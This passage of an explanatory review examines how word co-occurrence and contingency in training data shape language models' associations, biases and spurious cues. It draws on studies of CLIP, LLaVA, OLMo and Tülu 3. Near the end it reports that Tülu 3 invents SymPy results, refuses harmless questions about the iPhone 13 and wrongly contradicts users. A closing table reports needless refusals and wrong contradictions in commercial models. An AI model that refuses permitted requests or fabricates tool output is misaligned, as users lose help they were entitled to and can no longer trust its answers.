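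This score had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the pair count, 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 with the frequency of the object alone. The average score passed 0.9 once a relation's pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,100 times in GPT-J's data, 2,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and 4,400 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It made little difference when in training the pairs reached these counts. Larger models may need fewer examples, though three models are too few to tell.

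A model can also recall a fact without storing it in this way. The larger OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average and the formula's score was only 0.44. This complicates the older view that models fail to learn rare facts.

Merullo and colleagues counted pairs without correcting for how common each word was, so their result doesn't separate contiguity from contingency. They also didn't alter the training data, so the result doesn't prove that frequency is the cause. In a further test, they tried to infer frequencies in the training data from the facts the model had stored. They could often estimate a single word's frequency to within a factor of ten, but did little better than a simple baseline for pairs. The method therefore can't yet show which pairings were frequent in a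 secret dataset.

### Pairings in pictures and captions

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, corrected for common words by using mutual information. They studied CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and counted words in the 400 million captions of its training data. They then generated 200,000 pictures, each showing a familiar object with something that appeared alongside it in the captions often, rarely or never.

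CLIP recognised the object more often when it appeared with a usual companion. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5 per cent of pairs by mutual information than for the bottom 5 per cent, and the correlation between mutual information and accuracy was 0.97. This correlation must be between averages over groups of pictures, because a 14-point gap is far too small to predict the result for a single picture. The largest of four CLIP models still had a gap of 13.4 points, compared with 14.8 for the smallest.

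To test the effect more directly, Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of a second object onto ordinary photographs. Accuracy was up to 10 points lower when the two objects rarely appear together. This is better evidence of cause than a count alone, because the underlying photograph stays the same. Further training on edited photographs reduced the gap to 1 point for new photographs edited in the same way, but made almost no difference on the generated pictures.

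The problem also affects LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures by combining CLIP with a language model. On questions whose correct answer was "yes", LLaVA was more likely to say "yes" when the things named in the question often appeared together in captions (correlation 0.77). Qu and Xie infer that LLaVA tends to say "yes" to questions about things that often appear together, whatever the picture shows.

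That inference also depends on whether LLaVA says "yes" more often to questions about common pairs when the right answer is "no". If it does, it is ignoring the picture; otherwise, it may just be better at recognising familiar combinations. Qu and Xie report the pattern only for questions whose right answer was "yes". Accuracy on all yes-or-no questions also rose with mutual information, so familiar pairings helped accuracy more than they hurt it on this test.

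### Diseases and groups of people

A wrong association between a disease and a group of people could affect somebody's diagnosis, whereas a mistake about who owns Bell Labs does little harm. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compared how diseases are associated with groups of people in the training text, in the models and in the US population.

They searched the Pile for the names of 89 diseases near words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender categories, within windows of 50 to 250 tokens. They then measured how strongly models favoured sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", averaging over ten wordings. They took real prevalence from official health statistics, which were consistent enough for only 15 of the diseases.

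For each disease, this gives three rankings of the groups. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of groups in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six groups make 15 pairs. If two rankings put 12 of those pairs in the same order and 3 in the opposite order, τ is 0.6. τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Chen and colleagues report that the models' preferences followed the differences in the text across model sizes and designs, and differed substantially from real prevalence. They also compared models before and after post-training in English, Spanish, French and Chinese, and found that post-training did little to resolve the inconsistencies between languages.

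People write "male breast cancer" because the disease is unusual in men, but they rarely write "female breast cancer". Counting those phrases would greatly overstate the share of patients who are men, so a model that predicts the text well can still be wrong about that share.

The counts are rough because "white" and "black" often have nothing to do with race, as in "white blood cells". Chen and colleagues tried software that could tell the uses apart, but it was too slow for so much text. They also measured the probability a model assigned to a sentence, which doesn't directly measure the advice it would give about a patient. A model might associate a disease with one group and still diagnose it correctly in another when the symptoms are clear.

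*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) cites earlier work that found racial and gender bias in GPT-4 when it made up example patients, recommended tests and diagnosed diseases. The paper compares those outputs with associations in commonly used training datasets and with real prevalence. This comparison can reveal a resemblance, but it can't show that the associations caused the bias, because GPT-4's own training data is secret. A stronger test would use an open model, change only the patient's race or gender, and check whether the diagnosis shifts in the direction the word counts predict.

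### When co-occurrence helps a model tell true from false

Co-occurrence can also usefully teach a model that accurate statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat. A model can therefore predict a text better by keeping track of whether the text has been accurate so far.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose this as one reason why many models have a "truth direction", a direction in their internal numbers that separates true statements from false ones. They first looked for clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events. About 2.1 per cent of events were labelled "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. However,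 the label seems to mark events that an article presents as not having happened, which is different from marking false statements, because a sentence such as "The minister did not resign" may be true.

Their main experiment used an artificial language in which every text consists of two facts. With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise both objects are random. If there are many possible objects, knowing which kind of text it is saves the model, on the second fact, an average of

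−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits

Whether a text is correct carries 1 bit of information when half of the texts are correct, but only about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. Even then, small models learned to distinguish correct texts from incorrect ones. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. It did not appear when every text was correct, which makes sense because there was nothing to distinguish.

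The mechanism depends on facts the model has memorised. The object in the text and the object the model predicts for that subject partly cancel in the model's activations if they match, but not if the object in the text is wrong. A later step that rescales the activations turns this difference into a clean separation between true and false statements.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, on sentences about the languages people speak. Two false sentences at the start of the prompt made the next correct answer about 4.6 times less probable than two true ones did. Shifting the model's internal numbers towards the "true" side partly reversed the drop. So the tendency that helps a model recognise reliable text can also make it less accurate after someone else's mistakes. The researchers regard their small model as a proof of concept and don't expect large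 models to work exactly the same way.

"True" in this account means consistent with most of the training data, which raises the question of what happens when the data contain a falsehood as often as the truth.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In the other, the errors for each type of problem all followed a single false rule, so the wrong answers were consistent with one another.

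Earlier work usually measured whether a model preferred the correct answer to one particular wrong answer. This is misleading when there are many possible errors. Suppose that a model just copies the frequencies in its data, and that the errors are spread evenly over ten forms. It will give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05, so it will seem to prefer the truth by ten to one. Krestnikov instead measures

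share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)]

A model that only copies frequencies scores 50 per cent on this test, however many forms the errors take. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0 per cent, a modest preference for the truth. Smaller models showed no such preference on this dataset. With the consistent false rule, scores ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent, and were close to 50 after Krestnikov allowed for the slightly shorter wrong answers, so truth and consistent falsehood were roughly tied.

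The model preferred consistent falsehoods when they were more common than correct solutions. In a related dataset, it preferred them in 72 per cent of comparisons when they made up 60 per cent of the solutions, and in 90 per cent when they made up 80 per cent. Errors that vary can also reduce the correct share if the model can predict them. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct share was 54 to 57 per cent with random errors, but 43 to 45 per cent when a visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared. Even so, the correct answer remained more likely than the specific wrong answer used in training, so the models may have become less certain without coming to prefer the false one.

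The title of Krestnikov's paper refers to the idea that training favours the truth because the truth is easier to compress, but the revised version no longer treats this as established. If that were right, more complicated false rules should have been at a greater disadvantage, but they weren't once the measure included every possible wrong answer. One simple false rule also lost slightly to the truth at every size, and Krestnikov can't explain why.

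These were small models trained mostly on school mathematics, so the percentages won't carry over to a large model trained on the web. But people repeat a popular myth in much the same form, which makes it more like the consistent rule than the random errors. The same may be true of popular stories about AI.

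## When does an association learned from co-occurrence spread to new cases?

Counting words can show which associations a model has, but not how far they will generalise. Two groups of researchers tested this by finetuning models on invented facts, and their results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that models could repeat the facts but often failed to use them. Huang and colleagues found that models generalised from the facts too easily. After learning that a few people born in Brazil code in a particular programming language, the models predicted the same for other people born there.

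### Facts that a model can repeat but not use

Zhang and colleagues invented 20 countries, such as Andoria, each with a capital famous for some animal. They wrote narrative text that states each fact outright, in about ten wordings, and indirect text that only implies it. Some indirect passages assign each of several cities a colour and then give the colour of Andoria's capital, implying which city is the capital. Others are multiple-choice questions in which the answer is just a letter.

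The researchers finetuned Gemma 7B and two sizes of Llama 3 on one kind of text or the other, then measured two ratios:

comparison ratio = P("Copperton" given "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(another city given the same words)

negation ratio = P("Copperton" given "The capital city of Andoria is") / P("Copperton" given "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the fact should score well above 1 on both the comparison ratio and the negation ratio. If a model has only linked the names, its comparison ratio will still be high, but its negation ratio will be close to 1, because adding "not" leaves the names in place. Narrative training produced this second pattern, whereas both ratios were high after training on the indirect text.

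The models also answered questions that required them to do something with the facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Llama 3 8B, narrative | Llama 3 8B, indirect | Gemma 7B, narrative | Gemma 7B, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Reversed question | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
| Comparison of two animals | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
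| Two-step question | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

A simple question asks which animal Copperton is famous for, and a reversed one asks which city is famous for its lion. A comparison might ask which of two cities' famous animals runs faster, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The two-step question asks which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, without naming Copperton. Llama 3 70B, a larger model, was no better at this, scoring 35.0 per cent after narrative text and 91.2 per cent after indirect text.

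The table leaves out a multiple-choice test, on which Llama 3 8B scored 58.2 per cent after training on narrative text and 98.8 per cent after training on indirect text. Some of the indirect passages are multiple-choice questions, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the test is not meaningful for a model trained on that format.

They conclude that models store word co-occurrence and true factual association as two different kinds of knowledge. A simpler explanation for the large difference in scores is that the indirect text may give the model practice in using a fact, rather than a different kind of knowledge. To predict that Andoria's capital is green, a model must work out which city in the passage is the capital and then find its colour, without writing down the intermediate step. The two-step question requires much the same skill.

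The indirect text doesn't get rid of co-occurrence either. The researchers picked the wrong cities at random for each passage, so Copperton appears in every passage about Andoria's capital, while any other city appears in only some of them. A model could learn from this which city goes with Andoria. The narrative models learned more than which words go together. They got 35 to 39 per cent of the two-step questions right, while guessing among the 20 animals would get about 5 per cent.

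Zhang and colleagues also tested where the network stored each kind of knowledge by restoring the original weights a few layers at a time. After narrative training, answers to simple questions depended mostly on the middle layers, whereas after indirect training they depended on the lowest third. Yet when the researchers trained only the lowest ten layers of Llama 3 8B on narrative text, the model again answered every simple question but only 40.5 per cent of the two-step ones. The less useful form of knowledge can evidently be stored in the lower layers too, so location is only a rough guide to which form a model has learned.

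The gap was smaller for real facts. On questions that combine recent additions to Wikipedia with other facts, Llama 3 8B scored 27.4 per cent before finetuning, 61.3 per cent after training on plain statements and 74.6 per cent after training on indirect ones. Training on plain statements can therefore support a fair amount of reasoning, perhaps because earlier training had already covered many of the people and places involved. These tests also didn't let the models reason in writing. A model that can give Andoria's capital and Copperton's animal separately might well answer the two-step question if it could write "Copperton" first, though Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this did not solve the problem.

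Sometimes a model can't answer simple questions about facts it has memorised. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes a model pretrained on biographies until it could predict the first token of each fact more than 99 per cent of the time. After being finetuned to answer questions about half of the people, it scored close to zero on questions about the other half, even when pretraining had shown it each person 1,350 times. It did better if the biographies had described each person in varied ways.

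*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a mathematical account of a similar failure in a much simpler model. Finetuning does not have to repeat every fact, but it must cover enough of the ways the pretraining text expressed such facts. Otherwise, the model cannot retrieve the facts in the new format, even though they remain in its weights.

### Traits that spread to new people

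Huang and colleagues used 100 invented names, divided into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a fact and a trait. For example, the people in one group were all born in Brazil and all coded in Assembly. The training data gave the birthplace of all 100 people, but the programming language of only four in each group. The researchers then tested whether the model predicted the right language for the other 16.

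A person's country and programming language co-occur only across documents about that person. For example, one sentence gives Daniel Gray's birthplace and another, in a different document, gives his programming language.

The researchers tried five pairings. In one, people spoke the language of the city they lived in, such as French in Paris. Another mismatched the same cities and languages, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin. The other three paired countries with programming languages, professions with disliked colours, and sports with favourite music.

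The table gives the average rank of the right answer among ten candidates, the five facts and the five traits. A rank of 0 means the model put the right answer first.

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
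| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models did almost perfectly when the pairing matched the real world. They had already learned from pretraining that people in Paris usually speak French, so the new data only confirmed it.

The baseline for the other columns is an average rank of 2.0, which a model would get if it had learned only that "codes in" is followed by a programming language and then guessed among the five. Of the 20 results for made-up pairings, 17 are better than that, but only half are below 1. Gemma's 0.19 for country and code is strong evidence that it extended the pattern, whereas OLMo's 1.84 for profession and colour is barely better than guessing. Qwen did worse than the baseline on two pairings. Huang and colleagues also tried several learning rates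 and reported the one with the best test result, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should.

They repeated the test with 500 real names, ten birthplaces and ten sports, giving both the birthplace and the sport for half of the people. Guessing among the ten sports would give an average rank of 4.5, and the models averaged between 0.68 and 3.30. Llama's result varied so much between runs that its average is not very informative. The effect is therefore not limited to invented people, but its strength depends a lot on the model and the pairing.

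### Why gradient descent links the fact to the trait

To explain the spread, Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single attention layer. Its attention looks up two tokens, a person and a relation such as "codes in". A value matrix turns each of these tokens into a list of numbers, and an output matrix turns the list into a score for every possible answer. Multiplying the two matrices gives one table of weights, W. If attention treats the person and the relation equally, the score is

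score = W(answer, person) + W(answer, relation)

The weights for "codes in" can make programming languages more likely than countries, but they are the same for everybody, so only the weights for the person can make Assembly more likely than Python.

Real transformers train their output and value matrices separately, and they learn something different from a model that trains the two merged into a single matrix, W. Theorists often study the merged model because its mathematics is easier and W can represent anything that the two matrices can.

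To see why, suppose there are only two countries, Brazil and Japan, and two programming languages, Assembly and Python. The training data give both the birthplace and the language of Ana (Brazil, Assembly), but only the birthplace of Daniel (Brazil). They also include two people from Japan, one whose language is given as Python and one whose language is not given. The table below shows how far one answer is ahead of the other for each person.

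| | Ana | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil ahead of Japan by | 1 | 1 |
| Assembly ahead of Python by | 1 | *x* |

Under cross-entropy the weights keep growing, so only their proportions converge. Under some technical conditions, these proportions approach those of the smallest table that scores every right answer in the training data at least 1 higher than any wrong answer. The training data do not determine *x*, because they do not include Daniel's programming language. *x* therefore takes whatever value makes the table smallest, which depends on how size is measured.

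For the merged matrix, the relevant size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

Frobenius norm = √(1² + 1² + 1² + x²) = √(3 + x²)

This is smallest when *x* is 0, so the merged model has no preference between Assembly and Python for Daniel.

For separate matrices, gradient descent favours small entries in the output and value matrices, not in their product. The smallest possible total, half the sum of all their squared entries, equals the nuclear norm of the product. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure the strengths of the independent patterns that make up the table. For a two-by-two table, it is the square root of the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant:

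nuclear norm = √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

Trying a few values of *x* gives:

| *x* | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

The nuclear norm is smallest at *x* = 1, where the model favours Assembly for Daniel as strongly as for Ana. The two rows of the table are then identical, so a single pattern accounts for both birthplace and programming language. At *x* = 0, a second pattern is needed to distinguish Daniel from Ana, which makes the nuclear norm larger.

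The value matrix gives Ana and Daniel each a list of numbers, and training pushes the two lists in a similar direction because both people were born in Brazil. Training on Ana also makes the output matrix give Assembly a high score for lists like hers, which now include Daniel's. In the merged matrix, by contrast, the weight between Daniel and Assembly is a separate number, and no training example makes it differ from the weight between Daniel and Python.

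When most people in a group resemble Daniel, the link weakens but does not disappear. Huang and colleagues show that *x* is then the square root of the ratio of people with a known trait to people without one. Their experiments with larger models used four people with a known trait and 16 without, which makes *x* 0.5. One example per group is enough to produce some preference. They confirmed the difference between the two versions in a small one-layer model with 80 subjects and 20 pairings, where a quarter of the subjects had both the fact and the trait. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices extended the pattern to the other subjects.

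The proof does not depend on causality. It uses "Brazil" and "Assembly" only as labels, so replacing them with "Paris" and "French" would not change any of the numbers. The real pairing did better in the larger models because those models had already learned it. The one-layer model started without that knowledge.

The proof covers a single layer with simplified attention, and its result for separate matrices assumes that the attention pattern stays fixed. It shows that gradient descent can link unrelated facts without any special mechanism for reasoning, but not that Gemma or Llama links them this way. It also can't explain why Qwen extended some pairings and not others.

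### Why one association spread and the other did not

The two sets of experiments test different abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' data, each country has its own capital, so learning that Copperton is the capital of Andoria gives no hint about the capital of any other country. The difficult questions test whether the model can use the same fact in a new way. In Huang and colleagues' data, several people share the same pairing, and the test question keeps the wording of the training sentences and changes only the person.

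The one-layer model can go straight from Daniel to Assembly, without recalling Brazil, because Daniel's numbers resemble Ana's. This test therefore needs only one step, although it seems to need two, like the test that goes from Andoria to Copperton to the lion. Andoria has no counterpart like Ana, because no other country in the data has Copperton as its capital, so no example connects a similar country with the lion.

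A pairing of two words in a sentence is therefore different from a regularity across many subjects, and Huang and colleagues' models learned a regularity. The training data give the programming languages of 20 people. All four of those born in Brazil code in Assembly, and none of the other 16 do:

contingency = 4/4 − 0/16 = 1

This is the highest possible value. Someone who knew nothing about countries or programming would be right to expect Assembly from the next Brazilian. If all five languages seemed equally likely at first, a standard rule for estimating probabilities from a few cases would raise the probability of Assembly from 1/5 to 5/9 after four matches out of four.

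Huang and colleagues call the made-up pairings hallucinations because people know that birthplace doesn't determine which language somebody codes in. But it does in their invented world, so the models' guesses about the other 16 people are correct by design. If the models made an error, it was giving too much weight to four examples and too little to what pretraining had taught them about programmers.

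These experiments therefore don't show that co-occurrence is enough for a trait to spread. To test that, researchers could assign languages to the people in each group at random, so that a few Brazilians are still paired with Assembly, but no more often than anyone else. The one-layer account suggests that the preference would then disappear. Huang and colleagues did not run this comparison. They also did not test imperfect regularities, such as a trait shared by three people out of four in a group, although most regularities in real data are imperfect.

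### Which new cases an association reaches

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the training data gave everyone's birthplace, so the groups were explicit. In other cases, a model has to rely on groups it learned in pretraining. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) tests how well models do this.

The researchers gave arbitrary labels to categories that models already knew. For example, they might label every European place "crab" and every Asian place "zebra". They then finetuned models on the labels of some places, presented as emblems in a novel, without mentioning continents or explaining the rule. A model that had learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab then had to choose an emblem for Munich. They did this with 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, some of them post-trained. Each category had at least four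 examples in the finetuning data.

All the models learned their training examples perfectly, but how well they extended the labels to new cases varied by relation. The best predictor was how well a linear classifier could identify the original category from the model's internal activations before finetuning. Across relations, the classifier's performance and the model's generalisation had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could recall the category, the number of subjects and categories, and how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text.

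If a straight boundary separates a model's representations of European places from those of Asian places, a label learned for Paris can spread to Munich and the rest of Europe. If the representations are more tangled, the model may name each city's continent correctly and still fail to extend the label from Paris to Munich.

The models' mistakes support this explanation. When a model gave Munich the wrong emblem, Mehri and Schütze looked up which continent that emblem stood for. That continent was more often among the classifier's top choices for Munich than among the model's own top answers when asked which continent Munich is in. So a new association can follow groupings in a model's internal numbers that differ from its answers, and questioning the model does not reliably predict which people or things the association will spread to.

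Frequent pairings in pretraining may also help later associations spread, by leading the model to store the relation in a linear form. In earlier work, Merullo and colleagues found that models tend to store a relation this way when its subjects and objects often appear together. However, the two papers measure linearity differently, and neither tests both steps, from frequent pairing to linear form and from linear form to spread.

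### New facts that leak into unrelated answers

An association can also spread when no group justifies it. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) taught models one short text at a time and looked for its effects on other answers. One text claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. It wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

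The researchers generated 1,320 such texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords. The keywords were colours, places, jobs and foods, including "mauve", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis". The texts ranged from true statements through tall tales to randomly shuffled words. For each one, the researchers took a fresh copy of a model and continued its ordinary training, putting the text into 20 to 40 batches of eight examples in a row. They measured the leak as

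priming score = average of [ P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training) ]

over prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is".

The best predictor of how much a keyword leaked into other answers was the probability the model gave it in its text before training. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 leaked, while more probable ones leaked very little. This pattern held for models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families, and it appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart.

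Because the score is a ratio, it can be large even when the word remains unlikely. For example, a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a score of 1,000. Sun and colleagues therefore also generated answers and found that the keyword appeared more often. The rarity of words like "vermilion" cannot explain the pattern, since it also appeared when they compared the 110 texts that shared a keyword. Rewording the most affected texts to make the keyword less surprising reduced the leak, which suggests that surprise is a cause, although rewording also changes other features of a text.

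Prediction-error learning may explain this. The more surprising a word is, the more its score must rise before the model predicts it confidently. Raising a probability to 99 per cent takes an increase of about 16 in log-odds from 1 in 100,000, but only about 7 from 10 per cent. In the simple next-word model, every cue in the context receives a share of the increase, including "the color", which also appears in the question about sand. A few dozen batches of ordinary training text may contain few other examples to teach the model that different colours follow these words.

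This would explain why the leak was much weaker when the prompt was about a different theme, such as jobs or countries. But the researchers' own test only partly supports it. If the leak is a by-product of memorising the text, the leak and the memorisation should grow together during training. They did in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism.

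The vermilion case is closer to an effect of co-occurrence alone than the programming-language case is. A claim about joy is no evidence about the colour of sand, and nearly all the pretraining text about sand points to other colours. But the word "color" probably predicted "vermilion" within the short run of batches that contained the text. The model erred because a relation in a small amount of recent data overrode a much larger amount of older data.

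*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that models learn new facts more slowly in finetuning than facts that agree with their existing knowledge. Once they have learned the new facts, they may give more false answers about what they already knew.

### Whether these errors are unsafe

None of these experiments produced unsafe generalisation. Giving the wrong colour for sand or guessing wrongly how somebody writes software does no harm.

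However, the model in Huang and colleagues' experiment generalises as a stereotype does, by attributing a trait shared by a few members of a group to the rest. The mathematics would be the same for a damaging trait. Suppose a company finetunes a model on its personnel records, and all four employees from one country whose records mention discipline were dismissed for theft. The model might then treat the next applicant from that country as a likely thief. This would be discrimination based on four people, even though the model had learned an accurate pattern from its data.

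It is hard to say how likely this is in practice. Huang and colleagues studied traits such as disliked colours and favourite music, and they tested which word the model ranked highest, not how it would treat a person. Developers also train assistants not to make such judgements, which might stop a model from stating a stereotype openly without removing the association.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that as researchers strengthened a spurious correlation in artificial training data, models gave false answers that matched it, and did so with high confidence, which would make such errors more dangerous. Neither training the models to decline questions they could not answer nor checking their internal numbers prevented these errors. The paper also proves that a simplified kind of learner must rely on these correlations to generalise well. One that only memorised its examples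 would be easy to check but of little use on new cases.

A model can also do harm when a fact it has learned doesn't spread to new cases. For example, a hospital might finetune a model on plain statements that a new tablet contains aspirin and that a particular patient is allergic to aspirin. If the model behaves like those of Zhang and colleagues, it may answer questions about either fact correctly and still recommend the tablet to the patient, because noticing the danger requires combining the two.

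## How do incidental features of assistant training data trigger the wrong behaviour?

Developers finetune an assistant mainly to teach it behaviours such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests, correcting people who are mistaken and comforting people who are upset. The assistant must also learn when to do each. Training examples demonstrate the behaviours but rarely show when one should give way to another, so the model has to infer this from whatever the examples of each behaviour have in common, including features that nobody chose.

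### Why the quirks of a dataset become cues

Developers usually assemble post-training data from many separate datasets. Tülu 3, an open assistant that the research institute Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1, is a convenient example because Ai2 released all of the data. Its supervised finetuning used about 940,000 examples. One set of mathematics problems made up 6.8 per cent of them, about 11,000 examples taught the model to push back against users, and 220 taught it who had made it. Each dataset has a purpose, but also its own vocabulary and layout. Murray and colleagues call the datasets "chunks" and the process "chunky post-training".

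Nobody tells the model which dataset an example comes from, but it can often guess from the request, and the guess helps it predict the response. For any feature F of the request,

P(behaviour given F) = Σ P(behaviour given F and dataset d) × P(dataset d given F), summed over the datasets d

If feature F appears almost entirely in one dataset, that dataset dominates the sum, and F becomes a cue for whatever that dataset's responses have in common.

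The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85 per cent of those uses come from a single coding dataset. If nearly every response in that dataset contains code, then code accompanies "elucidate" at least 85 per cent of the time. If only 15 per cent of all responses contain code, using the word as a cue reduces the loss on predicting code from about 2.7 bits to 0.2, so training will favour a model that does this. Tülu 3 did learn to answer formally worded questions with code, even when the question was about language.

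A feature can be rare and still become a cue, because the formula depends on proportions. Tülu 3's data contain several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, which Apple released in 2021. These examples should have taught the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to refuse all sorts of harmless questions about the phone instead.

### Failures traced to Tülu 3's data

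A more damaging cue is LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In the large mathematics dataset, 23 per cent of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics datasets. In the large dataset, 65 per cent of the responses use SymPy, a Python package for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these responses it may make up the output.

Murray and colleagues tested the cue by adding LaTeX to problems from another source without changing their meaning. Tülu 3 then used SymPy 50 per cent more often, and its accuracy fell because the results it invented were often wrong. The behaviour persisted after a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

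Layout alone can also stop the model from reasoning. Some of Tülu 3's training examples have headings such as "Context:" and require it to extract a fact from a passage and answer in one word. The researchers gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3 wrote 70 per cent fewer tokens, often a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14 per cent. Another model, Qwen2-7B, barely changed, which suggests that the effect comes from Tülu 3's training data rather than the layout itself.

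The 220 examples about the model's origins also generalise too broadly, so Tülu 3 sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models. Other failures come from bad data rather than a hidden cue. In one training example, a parent wants to encourage a child to read, and the response is a short story about a boy called Alex. After training, Tülu 3 answers some simple questions with fiction roughly 8 per cent of the time.

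Murray and colleagues most closely examined a failure on questions about inventions. In about 250 of the push-back examples, a user asks when somebody invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the response is a denial. After training, Tülu 3 also generated text incorrectly denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

### What happens when researchers add or remove examples

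Tülu 3 might deny Franklin's invention simply because that form of question appeared with a denial about 250 times, which would be learning from contiguity. Or it might have learned that questions of this form nearly always receive a denial, which was correct in its data. Adding questions of the same form with true premises and correct answers can separate the two explanations, because it makes the wording a worse predictor of a denial without changing how many times the two appeared together.

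Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of true and false invention questions. The models denied fewer true inventions when the researchers added true questions or removed false ones. In every version, the models still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false inventions, so they were not just counting pairings.

This is close to a direct test of contingency in a model's weights, except that these researchers added the wording without the denial, whereas Rescorla added shocks without the tone. Their result rules out a learner that only counts pairings, but not one that tracks how often a denial follows the wording and ignores how common denials are elsewhere.

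In the original data, every invention question had both the same wording and a false premise, so the two cues predicted the denial equally well. Questions with a true premise have the same wording but no denial in the answer, so including them should shift weight from the wording to the false premise, as in the earlier Rescorla–Wagner example.

Leaving the other push-back examples out of the mixture also made models less likely to deny true inventions. In the simple next-word model, this would make no difference by the end of training, because the weight of the wording would grow to compensate. A real network seems to learn a general tendency to contradict people, which carries over from one kind of question to another.

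A second experiment studied a harmless behaviour: Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The pairing occurs in more than 100,000 training examples, and 93 per cent of responses to problems with parts labelled "1." and "2." contain the phrase. Models finetuned without the phrase never used it. In the other models, the rate of use rose and fell as the researchers changed how many two-part problems came with the phrase and how many came without it.

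So the cues in both experiments predicted the behaviour in the training data. The models learned a real contingency that the developers had not intended, which makes these cases of spurious correlation rather than contiguity alone.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) found that models often, but not always, did worse with a spurious correlation of 90 per cent than with one of 10 per cent.

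### Searching for failures in commercial models

Murray and colleagues also looked for five kinds of misplaced behaviour in commercial models, using a program that repeatedly builds new prompts from the features of earlier ones that caused failures. For each model and behaviour, the table gives the percentage of the program's 75 final outputs that counted as failures. "Detached analysis" means concentrating on the task and ignoring anything else that needs attention, such as the user's distress.

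| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Detached analysis | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Wrong contradiction | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Unneeded code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

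The scores measure what the search found, not how often the models fail on ordinary requests. A score of 100 means that the search found 75 harmless prompts that the model refused, and a score of 0 may only mean that the search was bad at finding that kind of failure. The commercial models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

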